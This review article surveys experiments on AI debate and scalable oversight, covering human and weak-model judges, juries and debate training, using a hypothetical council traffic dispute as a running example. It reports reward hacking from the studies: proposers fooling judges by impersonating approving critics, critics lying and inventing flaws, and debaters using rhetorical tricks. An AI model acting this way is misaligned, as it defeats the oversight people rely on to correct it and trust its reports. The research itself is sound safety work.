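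A person who defers to a model only on questions they can't answer can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions, and the model has a 75% chance of being right on each. The person alone scores 70% by guessing the rest, and the model alone scores 75%. If the person uses the model's answers instead of guessing, they score 85%, without detecting any of the model's mistakes on those questions.

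The transcripts don't prove this happened, because harder questions may lead to both longer conversations and more errors, which would produce the same pattern. On questions about long stories, where few people could know the answer beforehand, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

Their own experiments strengthen the worry. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw a one-turn debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who chatted with it and 73% for people who also saw the debates. The debates may have helped a little, but people would have done at least as well by accepting all of the model's answers.

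In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide them. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4 75%. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. One participant explained that nothing they had found specifically disputed it.

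This experiment didn't include an obvious remedy, an opponent assigned to find whatever counts against the answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method, including debate, had beaten open consultancy, where the system argues for its own answer.

In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's advantage over a single consultant depends on how often the consultant is right. Judges were right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and in 37% when it defended a falsehood. An even mix of the two gives 60%, ten points below debate. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, they would have been right 72% of the time, slightly more often than after debate. The two formats would give equal accuracy if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

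Debate can still be useful to a reader with a good AI system. People want oversight mainly for the cases in which the system is wrong, and in those cases judges of debates were right 70% of the time, compared with 37% for judges who heard only the consultant. But debate sometimes leads people to reject a correct answer that they would otherwise have accepted. Whether it is worth using despite this depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are.

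### When one side uses rhetorical tricks

To win, debaters may also exploit weaknesses in how people judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had access to the same facts and were not allowed to invent any.

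The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches in one of four ways:

- *Anchoring* changed where the side placed information it had already introduced, to take advantage of people's attachment to what they hear first.
- *Fallacies* added faulty reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's claim.
- *Jargon* added technical or legal language without adding evidence.
- *Verbosity* made the speeches longer and included an additional supporting reason.

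They did this sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the side accusing the innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An even split would become about 59% for the side that used the trick.

None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and with only 80 judges planned per trick, the experiment was too small to detect effects of that size. The verbosity estimate is the hardest to interpret because the longer speeches contained an extra reason, which a judge may sensibly give weight to.

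Liu and colleagues showed each manipulated debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tricks that had already worked on a model, and a random attempt would probably have less effect. But a debater trained against the real judge could well find more effective tricks.

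The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to choose it than the other judges were (48% versus 63%). Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who relied on other things, such as motive, were right 46% of the time. Neither comparison shows that a warning or a checklist would help, since people who notice tricks may already be better judges.

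Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap may not be due to speaking order, because the study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two in which it spoke first were easier to solve, that alone could have produced the gap.

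The tricks helped honest and dishonest sides alike, so they didn't favour falsehood. The effects might cancel out if both advocates used the tricks equally well, but not if only one side is willing or able to use them. For example, a residents' group whose system writes plainly could lose several points to retailers whose system writes like a transport consultancy.

### Whether a panel judges better

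Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win. They propose diverse juries as a possible remedy, because several judges with different weaknesses should be harder to exploit than one. They also predict that a jury won't help if its members share the same bias, because the majority will then make the same mistake.

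After their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 panels of three and counted the votes. The members of each panel had never spoken to one another.

| Way of combining judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
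| People who discussed it in a group | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People who discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The last two rows show the accuracy of individual people, and the first two show the accuracy of whole panels.

Majority voting was about as accurate as simple arithmetic predicts. If each reader is right 58.6% of the time, as in the combined groups above, and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence did slightly better, but the difference was only two verdicts across 72 panels.

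By the same arithmetic, majority voting lowers accuracy when panel members are usually wrong. If each is right 44% of the time, like the readers who began with a false belief, a majority of three will be right only 41% of the time. Panels in which most members had begun with the false belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate. This matches Voudouris and colleagues' prediction that voting corrects scattered errors but preserves shared ones.

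When groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes, their accuracy did not measurably change, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A council committee could apply this finding by having its members record their verdicts separately before any discussion.

Carro and colleagues deliberately varied the diversity of panels only in experiments with language models as judges. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while the reverse was true in the diverse panels. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus had the worst effect, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

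This is only weak evidence for diverse juries. The diverse judges also had different invented backgrounds, so either the models or the backgrounds could explain the benefit. They were also more accurate before the debate, which suggests that more of them still knew the truth despite their instructions and could share it. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, and panels of seven did no better overall than panels of three.

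The experiment also did not test the danger that the juries were meant to guard against, because the debaters argued for fixed statements and had no information about the panel. A system that could choose its claims would look for one that most jurors were likely to get wrong, and a trained system might learn where to find such claims.

### What the designs leave open

The debates in these experiments are short. In Carro and colleagues' study, a whole debate runs to 600 words at most. An obfuscated argument with hundreds of steps wouldn't fit in that space, so the experiments didn't test whether people can cope with one. They also didn't test what happens when a critic raises twenty objections to a long analysis and the reader has to decide which ones matter.

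Every question had a known answer, and the judge usually chose between that answer and one false alternative. As in OpenAI's trials with people, the judge could therefore identify the right answer by catching one side in a falsehood. A council member couldn't settle a question that way. Carro and colleagues left out politically divisive subjects because these often have no agreed answer to score against.

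Most judges were crowd workers or freelancers who earned an hourly rate, sometimes with a small bonus for being right. It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Council members have more at stake and may have staff to help them, but they may also have campaigned for or against the charge. Few of Carro and colleagues' participants were probably as committed to a view about supersonic aircraft. The results from Recchia and colleagues' freelancers, who spent 20 minutes on each question, show that more effort doesn't guarantee good judgments.

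Each person in the two studies from October 2026 judged only one scored debate, whereas a council member who saw the same two systems argue every month might learn which one exaggerates. In Parrish and colleagues' first study, judges who got immediate feedback improved by only about four percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. But the writers they read kept changing, so they had little chance to learn whom to trust.

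## Experiments with weaker models as judges

People are slow and expensive judges, so many debate experiments use a language model instead. Researchers choose a model weaker than the debaters to simulate a person judging a system that knows more. Early results conflicted. Model judges did well in Khan and colleagues' hidden-text tests, but several small ones became less accurate after the debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Later experiments have shown more about when a critic helps a weak judge.

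### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

The broadest early test, reported in Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), used 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-option questions. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

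Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every type of task. The results were much less clear when debate was compared with a judge answering alone.

| Task and judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Only the debaters can read the article; all judges but Gemma 7B | Better |
| The judge working alone can read the article too | Worse |
| Nothing hidden; Gemma 7B | Worse |
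| Nothing hidden; GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Nothing hidden; Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Nothing hidden; Gemini Pro 1.5 | Worse |
| Questions about images; Gemini Pro 1.5 | No clear difference |

The rows where nothing was hidden from the judge cover mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself. The two judges of intermediate strength showed little or no benefit from debate.

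Judges who could read the article did better by reading it than by listening to a debate about it. A council member with a short document should therefore probably just read it, but that isn't practical for a document of 5,000 pages.

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the judges had too little practice, since developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* recommends training the judge in debate experiments.

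### The dispute over consultancy

Kenton and colleagues called consultancy a weak comparison because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed everything it heard would be right 50% of the time if researchers assigned the consultant's side. The same judge would be right about 84% of the time, on questions where nothing is hidden from it, if the consultant were Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing for its own answers.

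This is the reason for open consultancy, which Elasky and colleagues credit to a 2024 post by Fabien Roger. But Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that open consultancy has the opposite problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge who always believed it would outscore most real oversight methods without overseeing anything. The score would reflect the model's ability and honesty, and the judge would have no protection if either failed. A reader commenting on the post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggested a harder test, in which researchers train a consultant to be convincing and to slightly prefer bad answers.

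Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose its own side. In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In *open debate*, a second copy of the model had to argue for the other answer. Judges then rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Because the model was usually right, overall accuracy was no better than in open consultancy, and it was lower when the articles were hidden from the judges.

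Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much more a system gains by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood, instead of measuring judge accuracy. If a judge gives a probability of 0.8 to a truthful system's answer and 0.6 to a lying system's answer, the *agent score difference* is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. This measure suits training, where the aim is to reward honesty, but a reader judging one analysis still cares mainly about accuracy.

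One study tested several formats on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It used a version of the score that runs from −2 to 2.

| What the judge gets | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, in which the judge asks questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

On this scale, the judge assigned an average probability of about 81% to the right answer when working alone and 85% or 86% after debates in which both sides spoke at the same time, a small improvement.

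The low scores for consultancy are more surprising. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues blame the questioning, which gives a consultant more chances to manipulate the judge. But they told only the consultant that its arguments didn't have to be correct. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect from questions in a preliminary test, so the instructions may explain part of the result.

A third comparison, *double consultancy*, avoids both problems. The judge reads a separate case for each answer, and the two sides never respond to each other, so any advantage of debate over this format must come from the exchange. Recchia and colleagues note that an earlier study of trained debaters found double consultancy the strongest of the alternatives to debate.

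### A critic that is free to agree

In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model wrote an answer, and a critic running on the same model read it and said whether it agreed. Then both argued for their positions, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this setup with open consultancy.

They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test where the solver has to work out a rule from example grids. The judge could see the whole problem and answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post updated in June, added competition mathematics.

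The main measure is *macro-F1*, which rewards a judge for recognising both right and wrong answers. For each kind of answer, it combines the share of such answers that the judge identifies with the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct. It then averages the results for right and wrong answers. If a proposer is right 75% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 43 out of 100.

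| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | With the proposer's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
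| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The first five rows show the original pairings. Debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three of them and made no clear difference for the other two. The large Qwen pairing's gain on code fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge had simpler instructions, so the researchers treat 7 as the safer estimate.

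With mathematics included, debate beat open consultancy in five of the eight rows. But in all three mathematics rows, the judge did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the longer defence led judges to accept wrong answers. For gpt-oss, debate only reversed this loss, since the judge scored 74.6 after debate and 75.0 with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, debate clearly helped in only four of the eight rows. At least in mathematics, a reader without a critic may do better to ignore an AI system's defence of its own work.

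One commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it penalises judges who mostly say yes, as they do in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues responded with plain accuracy figures. In the same five rows, debate raised accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 points. All five gains were statistically significant, though the effect is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### Two conditions for a useful critique

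Elasky and colleagues say that a critique helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says.

In the three original pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better at checking answers than a judge who saw only the answer. The critic was slightly worse than that judge for gpt-oss on code, and only 0.7 points better for the small Qwen pairing. In every pairing, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, with models that solved 60% to 74% of problems reaching 76% to 91% when they checked answers, so this advantage alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

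To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had worked through the answer or only summarised what the debaters said. The table shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had worked through the answer.

| Pairing | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| The three where debate helped | 78% to 100% | 91% to 100% |
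| gpt-oss on code | 67% to 82% | 16% to 31% |
| Small Qwen pairing on code | 61% to 67% | 25% to 53% |

In the last two pairings, the judges mostly stopped checking once a critic was checking for them. A council member who has been given a hostile review might easily stop checking too.

The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it is unclear which failure mattered. These rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often judges checked before a critic led them to a wrong one.

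The June update suggests that judges often repeated critics' mistakes. When the critic was right, the judge in the large Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.88, meaning that it classified about 88% of cases correctly. When the critic was wrong, recall fell to 0.47. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder in general, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping", despite instructions to check for itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so anyone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without running the judge.

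Kenton and colleagues asked weak judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, which either made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The researchers suspect that the judges replaced the debaters' reasoning with their own weaker reasoning.

### How large the gap in ability should be

A critic adds less when the judge is already good. Elasky and colleagues showed the same code debates to Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had played the debaters. It scored 80.5 after open consultancy and 83.7 after debate, a gain of about 3 points. Debate had raised the smaller judge's score by 14 points to 83.3, nearly matching the stronger judge.

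In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied four games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a war game. They gave models ratings like those of chess players and measured how often supervision succeeded at a given difference in rating. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but in every game the success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

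In the debate game, models with greater general ability got better results as judges but about the same results as debaters. This is encouraging because it suggests that a good model can judge well even when the debaters are very persuasive. But the questions came from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, so a judge could often answer them from general knowledge. Debaters would have more influence over the judge in a dispute about an unfamiliar traffic model.

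A critique helps a judge most when the critic is much more capable than the judge but the judge can still follow the argument. Gemma 7B in the Google DeepMind experiment was probably too weak to follow the critiques.

### Why one critique was enough

In the three original pairings where debate helped, adding rebuttals to the first critique left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In the other experiments, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one and three rounds, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found none between two and four turns.

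The tasks help explain this. If a critic gives an input on which a program fails, the judge can check the failure by tracing the program on that input, and no rebuttal from the proposer can change the result. On the puzzles, the critic could point to an example grid that didn't fit the proposer's rule. The format also left both sides with little to add in a rebuttal, since neither could change its position and both had already given their reasons.

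This seems to conflict with the theorems, in which each extra turn lets the judge settle harder questions, but the theorems concern arguments too long for the judge to read, where the debaters use each turn to narrow the dispute. In these experiments, the judge could read the whole answer at once. The debates were also free-form, without the rules about splitting claims and questioning saved copies that were developed in OpenAI's trials. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this style of debate.

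In the dispute over the 28 million in time savings, one critique is enough to show that the traffic study timed only trips into the charging zone. Whether drivers will return once the roads are clear is harder to settle, because the residents' system could answer the retailers' first objection with evidence from another city, and the retailers' system might have a good reply.

### Critics and judges that invent flaws

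Critics can also object to things that aren't wrong. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes made up problems. In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers.

The harm from false objections depends on how often the original answers are right. Suppose a critic catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly objects to 10% of right ones, and the judge always follows it. The table shows the number of mistakes in 1,000 verdicts.

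| Proposer is right | Mistakes if the judge accepts every answer | Mistakes if the judge follows the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 250 | 50 missed errors + 75 false objections = 125 |
| 95% of the time | 50 | 10 missed errors + 95 false objections = 105 |

The same critic halves the number of mistakes in the first case and doubles it in the second. The proposers in these experiments were right between 55% and 78% of the time, so a critic had many mistakes to find. With a more reliable proposer, a judge who doesn't check objections may be better off without a critic.

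Judges also invented flaws in correct answers. In the original code experiment, the instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased, work through an example, and demand a specific failing input before rejecting an answer. In some cases both debaters correctly said that the answer was right, but the judge made up a failing input, often with an arithmetic mistake, and rejected the answer. Removing these instructions raised the judge's score from 69.2 to 77.4 in open consultancy, where it hears only one side, and hardly changed its score in debate.

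### Systems that try to agree

If debaters don't have to win, they can try to resolve their disagreement before the judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult, mostly graduate-level multiple-choice questions. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers and one answer was right. In the cooperative format, each model identified the point that caused the disagreement, reconsidered the evidence, and could adopt the other's answer. The models had up to five turns.

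The table shows average accuracy across two pairs of strong models and two weak judges.

| Format | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The better strong model, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

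After a debate, the judges picked the correct one of the two debaters' answers 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. They did better when they read two separate cases, so the exchange between the debaters seems to have confused them.

When cooperating, the two models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The judge therefore contributed almost nothing, and accuracy depended on whether the models agreed on the right answer. Cooperation's 13-point advantage over debate thus doesn't show that the judges understood more. For the first pair, cooperation was less accurate than double consultancy. On average, it was also slightly less accurate than always accepting the better model's first answer, though a user would have to know which model was better.

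False consensus is the main danger. When GPT-4o reconsidered its answer, it moved to the right one 50% of the time, but 36% of the time it switched from the right answer to the wrong one. The models' stated confidence was mostly high even when they ended up wrong. The judge would also see two experts agree, which looks more convincing than a disagreement.

In tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but was about three points worse with the stronger ones, which could get useful information from a dispute. Jiang and colleagues also assume that both models are working toward the correct answer, but advocates would use such a format to negotiate a deal that suits their clients.

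Discussion doesn't help much when no participant knows more than the others. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), three small models judged whether a solution was correct, then criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. The models had the reference answer, so they only had to compare it with the solution. Mutual critique still lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. This fits the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions, since the critics had no advantage over the models they criticised.

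### Opposition or independent checking

In these experiments, independent checking explains the gains better than opposition does. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were not told to oppose the proposer, and they sometimes helped most by agreeing, which a critic required to object could not have done. Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct puzzle solutions when it judged alone. After it saw the critic's opening, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct solutions and only 8.5 points more of the wrong ones.

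When Elasky and colleagues added another consultant, which wrote and defended its own answer, the judge's score on code did not clearly change for the large Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the small one. The benefit came from a capable model examining the same answer the judge had to assess, not from a second opinion alone. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 said the whole set-up "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

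The most direct test would give the same judge a free critic and a forced one on the same tasks, but none of these experiments did that. They also used models that were not trained to win, and such training could make critics less honest.

The difference matters to the council member because the retailers' system will object to the analysis regardless of its content. Suppose one analysis in four is seriously wrong. An objection from the free critic in the earlier example raises the probability that the analysis is wrong from 25% to about 73%. An objection from the retailers' system leaves it at 25% until the council member looks at the reasons. A judge who merely follows the critic can therefore do well only if the critic is an independent checker rather than an advocate.

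If the retailers' system has had a fair chance to attack the traffic study and accepts its figures, that concession is better evidence for the study than an independent checker's approval, because the retailers had a strong incentive to find a mistake.

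## Training models on debates

Researchers have begun to train models on the judge's verdicts, as the 2018 paper proposed. In these experiments, the critics mostly became less honest during training, while the answers they attacked became more accurate. The critics' dishonesty matters less than it would in a deployed model, because developers would discard the critics after training.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael published the main forerunner in 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained debaters on two-option questions about long stories and assigned the wrong answer half the time. This can teach a model to argue well, but it can't teach a model to give better answers, because the researchers choose the answers. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues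 let the model write its own solutions and measured whether they improved. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward.)

### From a verdict to a better answer

One round of training in the DeepMind experiment works as follows:

1. The model, as proposer, reasons privately about a problem and writes a solution.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution and writes a critique.
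3. In some runs, the proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. A weaker judge model reads everything except the private reasoning and votes on the proposer's final answer. The proposer's reward, r, is its share of the eight votes, and the critic's is 1 − r.
5. The training program adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

The last step trains the proposer and the critic, but not the judge, by comparing several attempts at the same task. To train the proposer, the program generates several solutions to one problem and runs a debate about each. If three solutions receive seven, four and one out of eight votes in their debates, their rewards are 0.875, 0.5 and 0.125, and the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the first. To train the critic, the program keeps one solution fixed and generates several critiques of it.

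A user of the trained model would see only the first answer. In their account of the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may lie, so long as its attacks push the proposer toward correct answers. In the congestion dispute, the residents' group would get a system trained against many hostile critiques, none of which the council member would read.

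### Google DeepMind's experiment

The debaters were models of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them on its own. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

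A program could check every final answer, but Kenton and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the true answers in only one comparison run. Otherwise, they used those answers only to measure progress.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

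The last row is a rough ceiling, so the gap between it and the first row shows how much is lost by relying on a weak judge. Before rounding, that gap is 77.30 − 72.63 = 4.67 percentage points. Adding the critic recovered 74.74 − 72.63 = 2.11 points, or 45% of the gap.

That percentage is very uncertain because it is the ratio of two small differences. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.69%, the critic would have recovered 23% of the gap. If the peak with true answers were at the lower end of its interval, 75.85%, the critic would have recovered 66%. Only one run used true answers. The researchers also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes debate's lead look more certain than it is.

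The results after the peak matter more than two extra points. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell, because the proposer was learning to fool the judge. In an invented example of how both can happen at once, the judge assesses 100 solutions, of which 70 are right.

| | Early in training | After judge hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 65 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
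| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Correlation between verdict and truth | 0.63 | 0.20 |

The last row is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure used in the experiment. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the real runs, it declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

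The tricks were crude. In one late solution, the proposer had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that she had already typed the eighth of nine. The boss puts each new letter on top of the pile, and the secretary always takes the top one. The proposer assumed that she would type the ninth letter first after lunch, and got 128. The right answer is 704, because she may have typed the ninth letter in the morning, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. This run had no critic, but the proposer filled the rest of its solution with invented remarks in which a judge and a critic found the logic sound, and the real judge accepted the answer.

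By 30% of the way through the proposer's training, this kind of impersonation appeared about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak. On a task without one, such as assessing a congestion charge, nobody would know when the peak had passed, and the rising rewards would look like progress. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider a stable judge more important than the higher peak.

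To keep debate training stable, the researchers made each update to the model a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained the solutions. The proposer therefore changed more slowly in debate, which could account for some of the delay in judge hacking. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since the debate runs reached a higher peak and held it for more than half the training. The researchers also report that a single model trained directly on a judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

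Hacking the judge also seems easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, its skill at earning the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a weakness in the judge may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few problems and then use it on all the others.

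Two simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

### What trained critics learn

Early in training, the DeepMind critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which persuaded the judge, and to quibble over the wording of problems, which won it some votes but seldom a majority. Although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it ended up behaving like a critic told to argue against every solution.

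Some of its critiques were excellent. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression and gave a value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic explained this in under 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution.

The rules required the critique to be short. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor longer arguments. The accuracy of the solutions then collapsed. When the critic always wins, every solution earns close to zero, so the proposer can't learn to produce right solutions rather than wrong ones.

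The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for going over, and did not limit private reasoning. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training without some restriction like this. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. A critic might need more than that just to describe how a traffic study chose its comparison cities.

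The critic also benefits from speaking last. It can read the finished solution and choose an attack that fits it, while the proposer has to write something that will survive attacks it hasn't seen. In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic had the last word even when the proposer could write a rebuttal. This critic learned to reverse its verdict in its last turn. It also learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, which led a weak judge to reject more and more correct solutions. The proposer's accuracy kept rising anyway.

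Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then almost worthless to a reader, but training still favours right solutions, because they earn 0.10 on average and wrong ones earn 0.02. That difference could disappear, as it may have in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

It isn't clear why the judge held up so much better in the DeepMind experiment. Its problems were harder, its models were more capable and its critiques were shorter. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems before training, and suspect this is why the team limited how long it could reason. Wells and colleagues also showed only one run of each arrangement, so chance could have affected the comparison.

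Possible fixes include having both sides write their closing statements at the same time and penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is baseless. DeepMind tried giving the proposer the last word, which made no difference with the ordinary judge. It then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting the proposer rebut the critique kept verdicts more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy almost to the level it had reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique.

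In debates before the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations. The benefit of the rebuttal is hard to separate from the effect of slower training, because the three-turn runs trained the opening solution on only about a third of each batch.

In a separate test, the researchers trained the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so with reasonable accuracy, so its behaviour did not come from an inability to tell them apart. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to sway or its votes were too noisy.

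A critic trained this way would therefore be a bad adviser for the council member, because it has learned to win votes from one particular judge and will object to a sound analysis almost as readily as to a flawed one. It is useful as an opponent in training the system that writes the analysis.

### Whether the critic has to be trained at all

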